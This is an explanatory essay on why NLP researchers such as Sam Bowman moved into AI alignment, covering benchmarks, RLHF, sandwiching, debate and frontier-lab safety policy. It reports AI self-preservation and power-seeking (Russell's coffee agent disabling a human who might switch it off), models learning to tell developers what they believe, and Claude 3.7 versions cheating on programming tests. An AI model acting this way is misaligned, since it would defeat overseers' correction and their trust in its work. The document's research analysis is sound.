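# How NLP and deep learning researchers publicly explained their moves into AI alignment

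## What counts as a switch, and what a public account can show

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. Few people with established careers in mainstream machine learning worked on it before the late 2010s. Between about 2018 and 2025, a number of established researchers moved into it from natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language, and from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Several explained why in essays, talks and interviews. Samuel Bowman, who had built language benchmarks at New York University, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, both wrote public accounts.

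These public accounts are the most direct evidence of why researchers with secure careers changed direction. They are also easy to misread, because the basic terms have no settled meaning and because anyone who explains a decision in public is also defending it.

### The basic terms

Michael Zhang, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, explained the problem of alignment in U of T News' *Achieving alignment* with the example of someone who asks a robot for coffee and also expects, without saying so, that it will break nothing in the kitchen. The designers have to turn the whole request, including the unspoken part, into a number that a machine can maximise, and they may leave something out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment" for a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Researchers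 use the word in both senses, but a person who "moved into alignment" moved into research on the problem.

AI safety is a wider field than alignment and also covers misuse, model security and the evaluation of dangerous abilities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what makes a project part of the field. They propose including any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, which brings in work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They argue that in practice, many researchers and organisations reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems.

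The choice of definition affects when a researcher counts as having switched. A professor who spent the 2010s measuring social bias in language models was already doing AI safety under the broad definition, but not under the narrow one. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, says in a review of safety research that much relevant university work isn't labelled as safety, including work on interpretability (how a network arrives at its outputs) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail). A researcher can therefore enter the field while changing little except the label on their work.

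Capabilities research mainly aims to improve what AI systems can do. Much of it happens at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies also employ many alignment researchers, so anyone who joins one out of worry about AI is in the awkward position of working for a company that makes AI more capable. 80,000 Hours recommends the leading laboratories as places to learn, but warns in the same passage that working at one carries some risk of doing harm.

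### A new aim, a new employer, a new public position

People say that a researcher "went into alignment" when the researcher adopts a new research aim, joins a new employer, or takes a new public position, for example by signing an open letter. These changes often happen together, but only a change of aim is a switch in the strict sense. A researcher who makes that change may still run the same kind of experiment for a different purpose.

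Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, which shows who employs him but not what his aim is. Signing a public statement shows even less, because nobody has to change their research programme to sign. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions two such statements from 2023, by the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which leading AI researchers signed. Bowman's case combines employment, research aims and a public statement. He wrote his essay for an NYU website while on sabbatical at Anthropic, and announced in it a new research group at the university.

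Arrangements like that depend on how universities employ their staff. Tenure is an appointment with no end date, which the university can terminate only for grave reasons such as misconduct or a financial emergency. Tenured professors can drop the subject they are known for and start on another without asking permission, although they may have to persuade grant committees and doctoral students. During a sabbatical, customarily one year in seven, professors keep their post and usually some or all of their salary but do not teach. Many universities let them spend it at a company. A leave of absence holds the post open, usually without pay and often for a year or two, while the professor works for another employer. The rules vary a good deal between universities.

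Company employees tend to have less freedom than professors to change what they work on. Their managers have a say in it, so a change of aim more often requires a new team or employer, which outsiders can see. A professor can make a real switch that outsiders barely notice. A professor's move to a laboratory, however, can be easy to reverse. Someone on sabbatical still has a job to return to, so an essay written then shows less commitment than a resignation would.

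### Instrumental convergence

Several of the accounts rest on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a capable system the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Such a system might therefore be dangerous even if nobody designs it to be. The standard example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who used it in an online exchange with Yann LeCun, then a leader of AI research at Facebook. A transcript is available under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

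Russell imagined an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the human. Let the coffee be worth 1 and let *p* be the probability that the human switches the agent off first. The agent's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better for every *p* above zero, even though the set-up includes no desire to survive, fear or wish for power.

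LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. In arithmetic terms, designers can attach a penalty *c* to pressing the button, so that the agent presses it only if *c* is smaller than *p*. Russell did not deny that, but argued that designers keep getting objectives wrong. He used LeCun's own example of Facebook, which used to maximise clicks and had since stopped. They mainly disagree about whether people can be relied on to write in the right penalties before the system is powerful enough for a mistake to matter.

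The philosopher Thorstad has since separated the claim that power would help an agent reach a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would in fact pursue it. A third, much stronger claim is that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he holds that the leading arguments do not establish this. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would still not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that language models already have a fair grasp of such competing values. When he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, since a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what an agent with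 real tools would do.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He models agents that always choose the option whose expected outcome they rate best, and shows that power, on several definitions, is useful for most of the goals they might have. He also proves that no such definition ranks every pair of options, so in many situations an observer who knows nothing of the agent's final goals cannot use the result to predict its choice. Predictions are better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

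When a researcher cites instrumental convergence as a reason for changing fields, it matters which version of the argument persuaded them. Russell's coffee problem shows that an AI system can have an incentive to avoid being switched off, but not that catastrophe is likely. A reader can also accept that a researcher was sincerely persuaded by the argument without agreeing with it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

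The other recurring idea is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model (LLM), to handle a broad range of requests. An LLM is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Such a network continues a passage plausibly, which is different from doing what the user asked.

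One of the team's example requests is for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. In the first step, contractors write good answers to requests like this, and the model learns to imitate them. In the second, the model produces several answers to the same request and a contractor ranks them. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the last step, training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The team hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 requests for the written answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for the last step.

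The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT added invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues said they had captured mostly the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers, not a broader set of human values.

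Much of this is ordinary NLP work: instructing annotators, collecting data, and comparing systems on a held-out test. That helps explain how people from the field could say their skills would carry over. It also makes the work hard to classify. InstructGPT came from OpenAI's alignment team, and OpenAI (2022) introduced its commercial chatbot, ChatGPT, as a "sibling model" to it. A researcher could honestly call their work on RLHF alignment while a critic called it capabilities research.

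RLHF also has a limit, which some researchers began working on. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, the method is useful because people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. This advantage disappears once the model knows more than the person judging it. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In debate, one of the best-known methods, a model defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself, and the human supervisor decides who won.

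### The dates

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) reported scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's error falls as computation, data and model size grow. The error followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in one of these cut the error by about the same proportion, as long as the other two were not limiting it. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the network's depth made little difference. This was important news for anyone with views on timelines, or when AI will match or exceed humans at most cognitive work, because money could buy all three ingredients. But the laws describe error at predicting text, and they do not show when any particular ability will appear.

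OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), followed in May, though *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts the model's unveiling in July. The report notes that GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and could do tasks from a handful of examples or none, which GPT-2 mostly could not. On some tasks, though not all, it beat models that engineers had trained for that task alone. The InstructGPT paper dates from March 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

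A researcher who turned to alignment in 2021 had GPT-3 as evidence and a small audience. By late 2023, as U of T News observed, a question that had once seemed esoteric was at the front of public discussion. Researchers who moved then had better evidence about the technology and more company, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much each influenced their decision.

### What a public account is evidence of

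A public account is good evidence of what a researcher was willing to tell a particular audience at the time, but weaker evidence of why they moved. Researchers usually write these accounts when they have just joined a new employer or are about to start a new group, and they may want to recruit students, reassure old colleagues and get on with new ones. Explaining the move by the argument about AI risk helps with all of these aims. Salary, boredom, access to large models and the wish to work with friends help less, so researchers may leave them out. 80,000 Hours notes that academia generally pays less than industry, and guesses that this is also true of safety jobs. A professor who moves to an industry lab on principle will therefore often earn more too, and readers can't tell from the account how much each reason mattered.

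Selection is the harder problem, because researchers who considered moving and stayed seldom write about it. Suppose a hundred professors read the GPT-3 paper, thirty worried about it and three changed fields. The public record would hold three essays about how GPT-3 changed somebody's mind and nothing from the twenty-seven who worried and stayed. The essays could show how the argument persuaded those three, but not how often it persuades people. Others never encountered the argument. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, Bowman judged from conversations at conferences that a large majority of active NLP researchers did not know it. Open critics such as LeCun do write, but LeCun was rejecting the premise rather than considering a move and deciding against it.

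Researchers may also remember their move as simpler than it was. Someone who spent three years reading, doubting and making false starts may later attribute the change to a single model release, and anyone writing after ChatGPT came out has the benefit of hindsight.

Even so, a reader can ask of each account what prompted the move, what the researcher said would transfer, and what the later work shows. The best check on what prompted the move is something the researcher wrote before it. For example, any later description of how Bengio's views changed has to fit his comments in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, from about 2019. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, was already urging his field to prepare for the effects of much more advanced systems. AISafety.info's *What is Sam Bowman researching?* places his sabbatical at Anthropic in the academic year 2022–2023, after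 he had raised this concern.

Claims that a person's skills transferred to alignment need a record of what the person could do before the move. Bowman's statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Bowman* page lists benchmarking, data collection and human feedback among his group's methods. The statement is undated, but the page calls him an assistant professor, which suggests that it predates his sabbatical, since he was an associate professor by then. His earlier papers are stronger evidence because they show which of these methods he had used and when.

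Publications show what researchers worked on after a move, with whom and sometimes for which employer, without relying on anyone's memory. A footnote in Ouyang and colleagues' March 2022 paper lists Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, although both did the work at OpenAI, so both had left by then. Papers lag behind decisions, often by a year or so, and show what someone did more clearly than what the work was for. Frontier laboratories also keep part of their research private, so a short list of publications after a move is weak evidence for or against a switch.

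## Sam Bowman: from language benchmarks to alignment

Samuel Bowman made his name building tests of how well computers handle language. He finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2016, joined the NYU faculty the same year, and became the senior organiser of GLUE and SuperGLUE. These are benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers, and much of the field used them to compare systems. Models passed these benchmarks much faster than he had planned for, and he returned to this when explaining his move into alignment.

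### Half a million sentence pairs

Bowman described his early work in *Podcast episode* (2023), an interview with Christopher Potts, who had co-supervised his doctorate with Chris Manning. He had come to Stanford mainly as a phonologist, studying the sound systems of languages. A guest lecture on neural networks for language helped change his direction, because he felt he had something to say about the results. He then wanted to find out how much such a network understood.

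Natural language inference was a way to test this using only text. The system gets two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "A man is playing the guitar on a stage" implies that somebody is making music, contradicts "The man is asleep", and leaves open whether he plays well. One promising dataset had about 5,000 training examples, which proved too few. Bowman remembers that none of the ten or so best entries in a competition based on it used a neural network.

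So he hired people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to write new examples. They read a sentence and wrote others that it implied, contradicted or left open. Linguists use "contradiction" in a sense that most people don't, so the instructions described the sentences as photo captions, which contradicted each other if they couldn't plausibly describe the same photograph. The workers never saw a photograph, because it might have influenced them in ways that a text-only network couldn't reconstruct. They produced most of the dataset's sentence pairs, which numbered about 500,000, in eight to ten weeks. Neural networks at first only matched an older kind of statistical model on this dataset, called SNLI, but better designs appeared within a few months.

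The high scores that followed worried Bowman, because the systems did not seem very impressive in other ways. Too many of the pairs described children or dogs on a beach or in a park, and a model could score well by memorising what usually appears with a frisbee. So at NYU he and Adina Williams built MultiNLI from ten kinds of text, including news articles and telephone calls. Systems were trained on five kinds and tested on all ten. Bowman expected this to expose models that had learned only the quirks of their training data, but the systems did about as well on the unfamiliar kinds as on the familiar ones. He told Potts that he still didn't know why.

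GLUE followed in 2018 and combined nine tasks, some of which Bowman and his colleagues meant to be too hard. In one, the Winograd schemas, a system must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The developers of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, left this task out of their results because they considered it impossible, but better-trained successors soon managed it. Bowman had hoped for gradual progress on GLUE over a long period, but researchers progressed quickly, both on GLUE and on SuperGLUE, its harder 2019 successor.

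### The case against underclaiming

Many NLP researchers reacted to hype about their systems by stressing how badly the systems failed. Bowman thought they often went too far, and called this "underclaiming" in a paper he posted in October 2021 and published the following May at ACL, a leading NLP conference.

Some of the papers he criticised relied on old failures. In 2017 Jia and Liang altered reading-comprehension passages in a way that fooled the best systems of the day but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69, yet Bowman found recent papers that cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". He also sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. BERT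 did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd task. DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have studied with the same methods, reached 96%.

Bowman also questioned what tests built by adversarial data collection can show. In this method, people write questions until they find ones that a particular model gets wrong, and these become the test. That model then scores zero by construction, and similar models do badly too, whatever their ability. Bowman pointed out that the same method could produce a test on which a careful human scored zero, because people disagree about the right answer to some questions. He had a subtler complaint about papers citing Bender and Koller, who had argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. He accepted this if meaning is a relation between words and the outside world. But the argument implies nothing about how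 well the model will translate or answer questions, and other researchers were citing it as if it did.

All this may have a cause other than hype, since anyone who proposes a new method has an incentive to make the old ones look bad. One of Bowman's examples is a paper that cites Bender and Koller to motivate a new training technique. His remedy, which works in either case, is that researchers who report a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it.

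Bowman thought that underclaiming did practical harm because a company that sees a system working will not trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings that it is biased. In 2023, Potts raised the opposite worry with him. Potts said he received messages from people doing things like screening job applications with a model trained on film reviews, and felt the urge to tell them flatly that it couldn't work. Bowman answered that he had written for researchers, who should easily be able to show, without exaggerating, that such a screener would go wrong.

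The paper then turned to catastrophic risk, which NLP papers rarely discussed. Bowman wrote that researchers worried about advanced AI were focusing increasingly on language models but hardly talked with NLP researchers. If their worries were sound, he argued, NLP should put interpretability, control and evaluation ahead of building larger models. Even sceptics had a reason to engage, because one foundation alone had put more than $200 million into work on such risks, and NLP researchers could usefully correct any mistaken worries.

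Bowman summarised the worries as four hypotheses. Advanced AI could make the organisations that own it unaccountable. A system could learn the wrong objective, or fail to apply the right one in new situations. It could seek power as a means to a harmless goal (instrumental convergence). Since nobody can read a neural network directly, people might not notice any of this in time. He judged none of the arguments conclusive, but as far as he knew, straightforward attempts to refute them had all failed.

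The paper, which Bowman wrote before he announced his own switch, already contains most of his later argument. Its acknowledgements thank Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two prominent alignment researchers, so by 2021 he was discussing these ideas with people who worked on them. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, Bowman gave a more modest reason. He expected people to use increasingly capable systems for high-stakes work without conclusive evidence that they were robust, and he thought some of the resulting accidents could be catastrophic. He did not mention systems that seek power, though the statement is only a few sentences long.

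### The argument of the NYU essay

Bowman announced his change of direction in *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*, an undated essay on an NYU website for his new research group. He most likely wrote it in the second half of 2022. He went on leave that summer and was discussing the group in an interview by February 2023. In the essay, he suggests that anyone who doubts the models spend ten minutes with OpenAI's developer sandbox. He doesn't mention ChatGPT, which would have been the obvious suggestion after November 2022.

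Bowman began with GPT-3, which turned out to be good at learning a task from a few examples and at reasoning in written steps, although OpenAI had designed it for neither. Models had matched humans on most of the benchmarks that the field found credible in 2018 or 2019, the years of GLUE and SuperGLUE, and he called the overall pace "pretty shocking". He expected it to continue because scaling laws give companies reason to believe that a larger model will gain some ability valuable enough to repay its cost, even if nobody can say which ability or what risks come with it. He thought that even significant US or EU regulation would delay progress worldwide by a couple of years at most.

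Bowman thought that another decade of progress at the same rate could plausibly produce human-like behaviour in most aspects of language, reasoning and planning. If deep learning could produce such behaviour at all, he was almost certain that it would do so within a few decades, partly because some experiments already came within a couple of orders of magnitude of the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. Estimates of that quantity vary widely, which makes this a weak part of his case, but the argument does not need a precise date. He set aside robotics and whether such systems would be conscious.

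Systems like this would make existing harms worse. A government could assign the equivalent of one censor or intelligence officer to every citizen, and Bowman could imagine this leading to new and stable totalitarian states. People would also start to build agents, because a model that could write a plan, carry it out and revise it when something went wrong would be valuable. It could design and build a whole app from a specification. An agent's goals would not have to come from its original training.

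Bowman's central worry is a system that pursues goals in ways its owners cannot meaningfully oversee. His example is a system maximising the profits from a product, which would benefit from coercing customers into buying it and overpowering regulators or managers who might interfere. He writes that pursuing a typical goal "arbitrarily well" requires a system to keep itself running and gather power. The argument depends heavily on the word "arbitrarily", because a system that pursues its goal only moderately hard has much less reason to coerce anyone. Bowman does not claim that any 2022 model behaved like this. He says that a system would need a fairly clear picture of its own situation and its operators to do so, and that models did not yet have that.

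He finds this only partly reassuring, because it also makes the problem hard to study. If developers use RLHF to train a model to be truthful, a model that knows little about its situation will probably learn roughly to try to tell the truth. One that knows enough about its developers may instead learn to say whatever the developers believe. Both models give the same answer to every question the developers are right about, so the developers can't tell them apart by writing an answer key, as Bowman had done for years.

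Bowman saw two ways to avoid the risk. One was to stop all research that might lead to powerful AI, which would take unprecedented coordination and surveillance and give up most of the benefits. The other, which he preferred, was to make sure that everyone who builds such systems does so responsibly. This would require finding alignment methods, getting every serious developer to use them, and keeping the developers under democratic control. He estimated that a couple of hundred researchers were then working on it, with about 0.1% as much money as went into accelerating AI. He recommended alignment research especially to people with his training, because many of its open problems "look like NLP research".

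Potts asked Bowman what "alignment" meant. Bowman divided the work of building a system into two parts. Training BERT on large amounts of text teaches it about English and the world, which he counts as capabilities work. Training it further on sentence pairs mostly teaches it what the three labels mean and what the user wants done with them, which he counts as alignment. Potts said this was what everyone in AI did every day, under a confusing name. Bowman largely accepted that, but said the term became useful when one imagined a future system that knew how to do what people wanted and still didn't do it. Potts also asked whose wishes the system would follow, those of rich or poor people, present or future ones. Bowman said researchers usually leave that question to AI governance, but he wasn't sure he fully agreed with the division.

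His definition helps explain why he thought his skills would carry over. If alignment includes teaching a model what a label means, he had been doing a simple version of it since SNLI. But the definition also makes his move look smaller than it was, because the future systems he worried about would be much harder to supervise than a model that classifies sentence pairs.

### Effective altruism, funding and the laboratories

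One heading in Bowman's NYU essay asks whether he is really just talking about effective altruism, "Those Weird Rationalists" or colonising Mars. He answered "a little, but not really". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate part of their income, had inspired Bowman to give to charities unconnected with AI, and through this he met people in the movement. They talked about the long-term course of technology more than most people do, which helped bring the subject to his attention, but he denied that they had any special claim on it.

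Bowman is unusually open about this. He came to alignment partly through people he knew, although the benchmark results would have been available to him anyway. That doesn't undermine the argument, which readers can judge without knowing who introduced him to it.

He was equally direct about money. Some of the new group's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, and he told readers who wanted to do similar work to apply there. An older version of his homepage also lists data-collection grants from the US National Science Foundation and Google. The timing counts a little in his favour, since he had made most of the case in 2021, in a paper that acknowledged support from Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Apple and the National Science Foundation. But by the time he wrote the essay, his group depended partly on a funder that shared its conclusions.

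Bowman recommended jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research, a laboratory at Berkeley and Anthropic, where he was spending his sabbatical. He added in brackets that some of these were plausibly doing some of the most dangerous work in the area. He defended the recommendation by saying that, to the extent that they were hiring people to work on safety, "it seems worth making sure they succeed". This shows why a laboratory is better off with a good safety team than with a bad one, but he did not discuss whether such a team also helps the laboratory to recruit, gain trust and move faster.

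### Sandwiching

During his leave, Bowman led an experiment that applied NLP methods to scalable oversight. Scalable oversight is hard to study because researchers can't tell whether the supervision worked if nobody can judge the model's answers. Ajeya Cotra had proposed a way around this in 2021, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the result at the end.

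In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) borrow Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with a lot of outdated and false material. The question is whether a group of people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. They would have a capable assistant that they couldn't fully trust, as everyone might with more advanced systems.

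The team simplified the design by letting participants only talk to the model, not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of the experts. It used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of questions from school, university and professional practice exams. QuALITY, which Bowman's NYU group had helped to build, asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story properly takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the team allowed only five minutes to prevent participants from doing so.

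Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, then a different 100 without it. The team excluded one person per task for scoring too high alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), leaving eight in the results, because the sandwiching experiment required participants who needed the model's help.

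| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at written reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result and much higher than they had alone. Their methods were simple. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, to check whether the model's answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation from the story and checked whether it was in the text.

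Bowman and colleagues did not claim that the method would be good enough to supervise more capable systems. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which people supervising a truly superior system could not do. They were also too confident. Their combined vote was right 81% of the time on the 84 MMLU questions where it showed the highest confidence the scale allowed, which is too unreliable for high-stakes decisions. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false statements from the assistant because they knew too little to check them.

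The two tasks are also less alike than the table suggests. On MMLU the participants lacked knowledge, as a supervisor of an advanced system might, while on QuALITY they lacked time. The QuALITY "expert" they fell short of was someone who had read the whole story, and the model helped them search a text they could have understood themselves. The MMLU result is therefore more relevant, but the combined vote on that task closed only about half the gap between the model's best score and an expert score that the benchmark's creators had guessed.

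Still, the paper shows that the field could study scalable oversight with its existing question sets. According to its list of contributions, Bowman led the project, wrote much of the paper and did all the experimental work not credited to anyone else.

### Debate and GPQA

The NYU Alignment Research Group described its work as empirical research on language models, aimed at longer-term concerns about highly capable systems. About a dozen researchers joined at the start. Bowman wrote that university labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people" and that this one was meant to signal a commitment. His planned projects included debate, sandwiching, and testing whether a model's written reasoning matches what it actually does. In 2023 the group published work on debate and sandwiching.

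*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human experts, some of them recruited from NYU's debate team. A judge had to answer a hard question about a story without having read it. Two debaters who had the text argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and could show the judge short quotations. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge talked with a single expert, who argued for the right answer only half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were shorter. Earlier NYU experiments with only one or two rounds of argument had found no benefit, so a longer exchange may be essential.

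The group also had AI systems play the experts. Judges did better in debates and worse in consultancies when the experts were humans, who were more skilled than the AI systems. This makes sense, because a skilled consultant defending a wrong answer can mislead the judge unopposed, whereas a skilled debater faces an equally skilled opponent who can point out the deception. If the same held for AI systems as they improved, debate would become more useful just as supervision became harder. But the evidence for this is thin, because it compares people with the AI systems of 2023, which differed from people in more than skill. Also, the judges' only disadvantage was that they couldn't see the text. Quotations can make up for that, but not for a judge's ignorance of physics.

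GPQA, a question set by David Rein and other members of the group, dealt with that second problem. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts in those subjects. Other experts, who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions they identified in retrospect as flawed. Skilled non-experts got 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have given 25%. Such questions suit sandwiching because the non-experts can't just look up the answer.

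The hardest part of the set, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions. Both experts who checked each question answered it correctly, and most of the non-experts got it wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on these when GPQA came out. By the end of 2025 the developers of the leading models were reporting more than 90%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, from May 2026, still describes Diamond as a useful way to tell the best systems apart, but a model that scores 90% misses only about twenty questions, and a few flawed ones among them would make any ranking less reliable. The more serious problem for Bowman's purposes is that a sandwiching experiment needs experts who are better than the model. Once the model outscores them, the set still has an answer key, but it no longer represents a task that people can check and the model cannot do reliably. Models outgrew GPQA as they had outgrown GLUE,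 and it is now often used to test capabilities.

These projects reused much of what Bowman had learned from benchmarks, including how to get people to write good questions. SNLI had relied on anonymous workers with short instructions. He told Potts that he had since moved to platforms where he could build working relationships with individual annotators, then to Surge, which screened annotators for him, and in one recent project to advanced doctoral students. As models needed less training data for each task, a few hundred excellent questions became more useful than half a million adequate ones. Benchmark work also routinely measured how people perform without help, and sandwiching depends on that measurement.

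GPQA is also consistent with his objection to adversarial test sets. It selected its Diamond questions based on which people got them right and wrong. A low score is therefore evidence about the model, which it would not be if the questions had been selected to make that model fail.

Not all of these efforts paid off. Bowman helped with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition led by Ethan Perez to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks would have revealed problems that get worse with scale. The judges awarded several third prizes but no first prize, and Bowman told Potts that the idea had been something of a long shot.

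### A sabbatical that became a job

When Bowman spoke to Potts in February 2023, he was still planning to return to NYU. He talked about the people he wanted to hire there, about linking the alignment community with mainstream NLP, and about spending more time with policy researchers as his sabbatical ended. Instead, he stayed at Anthropic. On an older homepage, Bowman wrote that he was on research leave from 2022 "through at least 2025", was spending most of his time leading a group at the company, and was not accepting new students. On a later one, he says that he is on long-term leave from NYU, where he is officially still an associate professor, and that he led the Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024.

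Bowman spent about two years leading the university lab that he had presented as the sign of his commitment, and the job he had mentioned in passing, with a waving-hand emoji, became his main occupation. That doesn't make the essay insincere, since the group published the kind of work he had promised, and he may well have found that he could do more of it where the largest models were. But the essay was a poor guide to where he would work. His unusually long leave also left him the option of returning to the university.

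Bowman made the case for working at a frontier laboratory in *The Checklist*, published on 3 September 2024, when he was leading a safety research group at Anthropic. He wrote about what Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would have to do for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. He stressed that the company was not committing itself to any of it and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

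Bowman divides the future into three periods. In the first, AI cannot yet replace people in jobs they can do remotely. In the second, it can, and developers use it to do much of the remaining safety research. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman, and it is probably too late to recover from a major mistake. He writes that staying close to the frontier during the first period is "perhaps our top priority" because safety researchers need access to the best models, but that this is subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints. He calls scalable oversight, the subject of his 2022 experiment, the central pillar of the work on alignment.

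The plan's weak point is that it relies on AI systems to help make AI safe, and those systems would have to be trustworthy first. Bowman replies that the early ones need not be perfectly aligned, since people would not give them the most important decisions and would probably notice misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. He also wants safeguards that would work even if a system were trying to do harm. Whether this is enough depends on how long the second period lasts, and he warns that it could end abruptly.

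In 2025 Anthropic published a more detailed version of this approach in *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay credited to Bowman. It compares alignment to bowling with barriers along the gutters. Developers train a model as well as they can, then check it for signs of misalignment using several largely independent methods, such as reading its internal representations or provoking it with unusual prompts. If they find a problem, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. As a limited early example, the essay reports that tests on unfinished versions of Claude 3.7 revealed cheating on programming tasks, which changes to the training partly corrected. Bowman was also the lead author of Anthropic's August 2025 report on an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour.

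This approach reflects Bowman's background in building benchmarks, and it has a familiar flaw. Developers who retrain a model until it passes the same tests may end up with one that is only good at passing them, as happens when a field competes on one dataset for too long. Bowman acknowledges this in the essay and proposes using many different tests, on the theory that a model that is not yet superhuman could hardly evade half a dozen good ones at once.

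It is also more optimistic than the 2022 essay, in which Bowman wrote that most simple attempts to prevent deception and power-seeking had serious flaws. Three years later, he thought existing methods could probably align early human-level systems, at least under good conditions, and that widely used models had not departed deeply from what their developers intended. The change could be a reasonable response to three years of evidence. But the newer view also makes working at Anthropic easiest to justify, and his public writing doesn't let readers separate the two explanations.

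### The pledge to pause

Bowman's argument for staying at the frontier came with a condition from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. As he explained it in 2024, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and stops releasing or enlarging them if it can't demonstrably control the risk. The policy was also meant to set an example for other companies, which could no longer say that safety was impractical if Anthropic kept up with them while being demonstrably safe.

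In February 2026 Anthropic removed that pledge. A new version of the policy, which the company describes in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026), took effect on February 24 and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

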